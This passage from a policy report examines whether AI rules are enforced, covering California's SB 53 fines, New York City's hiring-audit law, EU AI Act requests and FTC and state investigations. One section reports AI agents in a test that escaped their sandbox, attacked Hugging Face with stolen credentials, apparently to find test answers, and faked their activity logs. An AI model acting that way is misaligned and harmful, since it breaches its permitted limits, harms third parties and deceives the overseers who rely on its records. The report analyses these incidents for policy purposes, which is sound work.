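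Lawsuits, strikes and protests were sometimes faster than legislation and sometimes slower. Protests and strikes brought results within months, partly because they could immediately interrupt a company's work or embarrass it. The authors' lawsuit took longer to reach final approval than SB 53 took to pass and take effect. But it relied on existing copyright law, so the authors did not first have to persuade legislators to regulate AI.

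A binding document and someone able to enforce it seem to have mattered more to whether constraints lasted than how hard people fought for them. The evidence only partly supports the view that constraints last longer when people have fought for them. Google's employees fought hard and won a promise that the company later dropped. The contracts and settlements were more secure, but so was the Nimbus contract, which no protest movement had wanted.

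All of these constraints survived the change of president in January 2025, unlike Biden's executive order on AI. That comparison overstates their durability, though, because the new administration had little reason to attack most of them. Film contracts and payments for pirated books do little to slow the development of more capable models, and the OpenAI conditions have yet to face a serious political challenge.

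Few of the results affect the decisions that worry people most about frontier AI, such as whether to train a more dangerous model or release one that has failed a safety test. Courts usually require an injured person and an existing legal right, but the harm from catastrophic risks has not happened yet. Pi and colleagues found that challenges to anticipated harms fared badly when they also threatened an institution's central interests. They suggest that campaigners in that position first collect evidence and seek procedural safeguards. Laws such as SB 53 could help by making frontier AI companies publish safety information that a plaintiff or regulator could later use.

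## Whether surviving rules are enforced

A rule that survives attempts at repeal may still have no effect if breaking it costs developers less than complying. The laws on frontier developers have only begun to be tested in this way. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

### From a duty to a consequence

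A developer that breaks a rule pays for it only if five steps follow one another.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can stop while the law stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone outside the company learns of the violation | The agency has no inspectors and relies on the company's own account |
| Investigation | An authority demands documents and questions people | A superior moves the case elsewhere or tells staff to drop it |
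| Proof | The authority shows that the conduct broke a legal duty | The agency cannot hire people who understand the technology |
| Penalty | A court or agency imposes a fine or an order | Officials settle for a promise to do better |
| Collection | The company pays or obeys | The company keeps its assets out of reach, as Clearview AI has done in Europe |

Small weaknesses compound along this chain. If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of following the one before, about 17% of violations end in a consequence (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). If a budget cut then reduces the chance of detection to 20%, that share falls to about 5%.

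Outsiders can rarely tell why an investigation changed course. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. This sequence doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer, and a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, after weeks of damaging press coverage.

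### What a fine is worth

SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue to recover them, according to the statute's text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Suppose a developer's published framework promises a safety test that costs $400,000, and the developer considers skipping it. Suppose also that if someone detects the violation, there is an 80% chance that the attorney general sues, and if he sues, a 75% chance that he wins and collects the full $1 million.

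| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75 × $1 million = $60,000 | Skip the test |
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 × $1 million = $480,000 | Run the test |

Complying saves the company money only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds. Even at 80%, staff cuts at the attorney general's office could undo the deterrent. If the office could sue in only 20% of detected cases, the expected penalty would fall to $120,000.

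The size of the fine matters as much as the odds of being fined. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million late in the bill's passage (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). With a $10 million maximum, the expected penalty would be $600,000 even at a 10% chance of detection, so the company would run the test. But if the test also delayed a model's release and cost $20 million in sales, neither maximum would be enough to make the company run it if skipping it counted as a single violation.

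European fines are much larger. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so a 5% chance of paying it has an expected cost of €30 million. These sums leave out legal costs and bad publicity, which may worry a developer more than California's fine does.

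### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has a longer record of enforcing an AI audit law than any frontier regulator. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

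In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so a missing report or notice doesn't show that an employer broke the law.

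Those figures describe the law's first months. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but it had received only two. Job applicants seldom know that software rejected them, and those who wanted to complain might not have got through. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of their test calls never reached the department.

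The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies, with the law's text unchanged, and found at least 17 potential violations.

Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would have produced more audits but not necessarily fairer hiring. Research cited by Gaikwad and colleagues found that the law required employers to follow procedures but left remedies to other mechanisms. Local Law 144 does not stop an employer from using a tool after publishing an audit that shows a large difference between racial groups.

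### Incidents that fell outside California's reporting duty

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape their isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials to attack Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

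SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law* lists four kinds of reportable incident. Two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control, count only if someone is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

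There was some room for arguing that the incident fell into that last category. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception, and METR's investigators reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A stricter regulator might have demanded a report on that basis, but it would still have had to show the higher catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

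Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts that summer. None of these incidents triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The main problem was therefore the law's narrow duty, which a larger enforcement staff would not have fixed.

Neglect would be hard to detect because companies send incident reports to the state, not to the public, and the state must leave trade secrets and cybersecurity details out of its summaries. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. But Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page notes that a developer may specify another reasonable schedule. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying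 with SB 53".

The incidents did create pressure for a stricter law. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. Governor Newsom ordered a review on 18 September, and Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that the review was to consider adding incidents like the Hugging Face attack to the definition. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would also require independent testing and let the state order a model shut down in an emergency. Legislators have not yet acted on them.

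### When a company interprets its own rules

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have implemented them.

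OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also act independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

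The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed. The dispute illustrates how hard a violation can be to prove. The law penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, so the attorney general has to prove what the company meant by a document it wrote itself. A precise framework makes a violation easier to prove and exposes the developer to more claims, so companies have good reason to write vaguely. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how detailed these frameworks should be among the choices that California still faces.

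SB 53 may have had some effect anyway. Without it, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, but in February OpenAI had to explain publicly why it believed it was complying with the law. Still, OpenAI released the model without the disputed safeguards, and there is no sign that the complaint led it to add them.

### The European Commission's first requests

The Commission used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. One set concerned safety and security, and the other copyright and training data.

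Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Many companies had apparently waited until the Commission could fine them. Some may have had a lawful reason, since the act gives developers more time to comply for models already on the market when the duty began.

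The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", which makes them sound optional. According to Mondaq, a simple request about certain AI systems is voluntary, but the Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to produce documents and can fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

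The Commission is also trying to depend less on what companies tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models, and said the act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore".

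So far the requests are the main evidence for that claim. The Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request is not a finding of a violation. No fine or recall is known to have followed, but four months is too short to conclude much from that. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, more than two years after the company's duties under that law began. Google changed how it displayed search results that September, so slow enforcement can still change a large company's conduct.

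The AI Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents. The Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's events but gave no details, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. It is therefore unclear whether either company filed a report.

### Investigations under older laws

In the United States, officials have mostly used general laws to respond to the incidents. The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls this the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports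 that they ask for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials.

No federal law requires developers to report dangerous incidents, so the FTC has to rely on consumer protection law, which would explain its request for marketing materials. The agency could argue that a company misled customers about its safety, but it would have more trouble penalising a reckless internal test that harmed no consumer. It confirmed the investigation without saying whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

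There is an obvious risk that the FTC will take political instruction. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, and in July the agency had proposed its theory for overriding state AI laws. Yet the investigation went ahead under a president who opposes new AI rules, so an administration's dislike of regulation doesn't always stop enforcement.

State officials have been at least as active. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), refers to California laws in general and alleges no breach of SB 53. Iowa's attorney general led a 15-state group that sought information from OpenAI. In October eight attorneys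 general sued the company under consumer protection law. The states were able to sue under old statutes within months of the attack, which supports Dickinson's preference for general law, though nobody yet knows whether they will win.

### Four arrangements compared

Enforcement depends less on one official's goodwill if other people can start it or supply the evidence.

| Arrangement | Who can still act if officials lose interest | Main weakness |
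|---|---|---|
| Regulator with discretion | Nobody, until its leaders or their priorities change | A budget cut or an instruction can stop its work |
| Mandatory independent audits | Auditors, as long as developers have to hire them | Auditors may depend on the developers for income and access |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who know about a violation | They risk their careers, and someone else must act on what they reveal |
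| Private right of action | Injured people and their lawyers | They need an injury, evidence and money |

A regulator with discretion can concentrate on the worst violations and overlook trivial ones. But it needs staff who understand frontier models, and developers want to hire the same people. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

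Mandatory audits provide regular checks even between scandals. Illinois will require them from 2028, and an early draft of SB 53 also required them. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, told the December panel described by Keith that his state was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Schruers of CCIA said legislators first had to define what an audit would measure.

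An auditor's access can be as great a problem as its payment. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. A statute could set an auditor's scope so that the company can't. New York's experience suggests that the statute should also require auditors to file their reports directly with the regulator, which would then notice if one was missing.

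Whistleblowers are most useful for detecting violations, because much of the dangerous work on frontier models happens inside companies. Late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, a change Winshell (2025) criticises in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) reports that whistleblowers who sue can obtain only court orders and legal fees. For example, an engineer who lost $500,000 in pay after reporting a danger could not recover it under that provision.

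A private right of action is the hardest of the four for an administration to disable, but SB 53 doesn't include one, as National Law Review notes. Even where an injured company can legally sue, it may prefer not to. Hugging Face knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked it, but Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face and may not want to sue OpenAI, a large customer for its chips.

These arrangements work better together. An employee could reveal that a developer had hidden a failed test from its auditor, and an injured customer could use the audit report as evidence. Legislators could also follow the Clean Air Act and let outsiders sue a regulator that misses a fixed deadline, such as one for publishing audit results. Such suits would help least when a regulator chooses not to pursue a particular company, because American courts usually leave that decision to officials.
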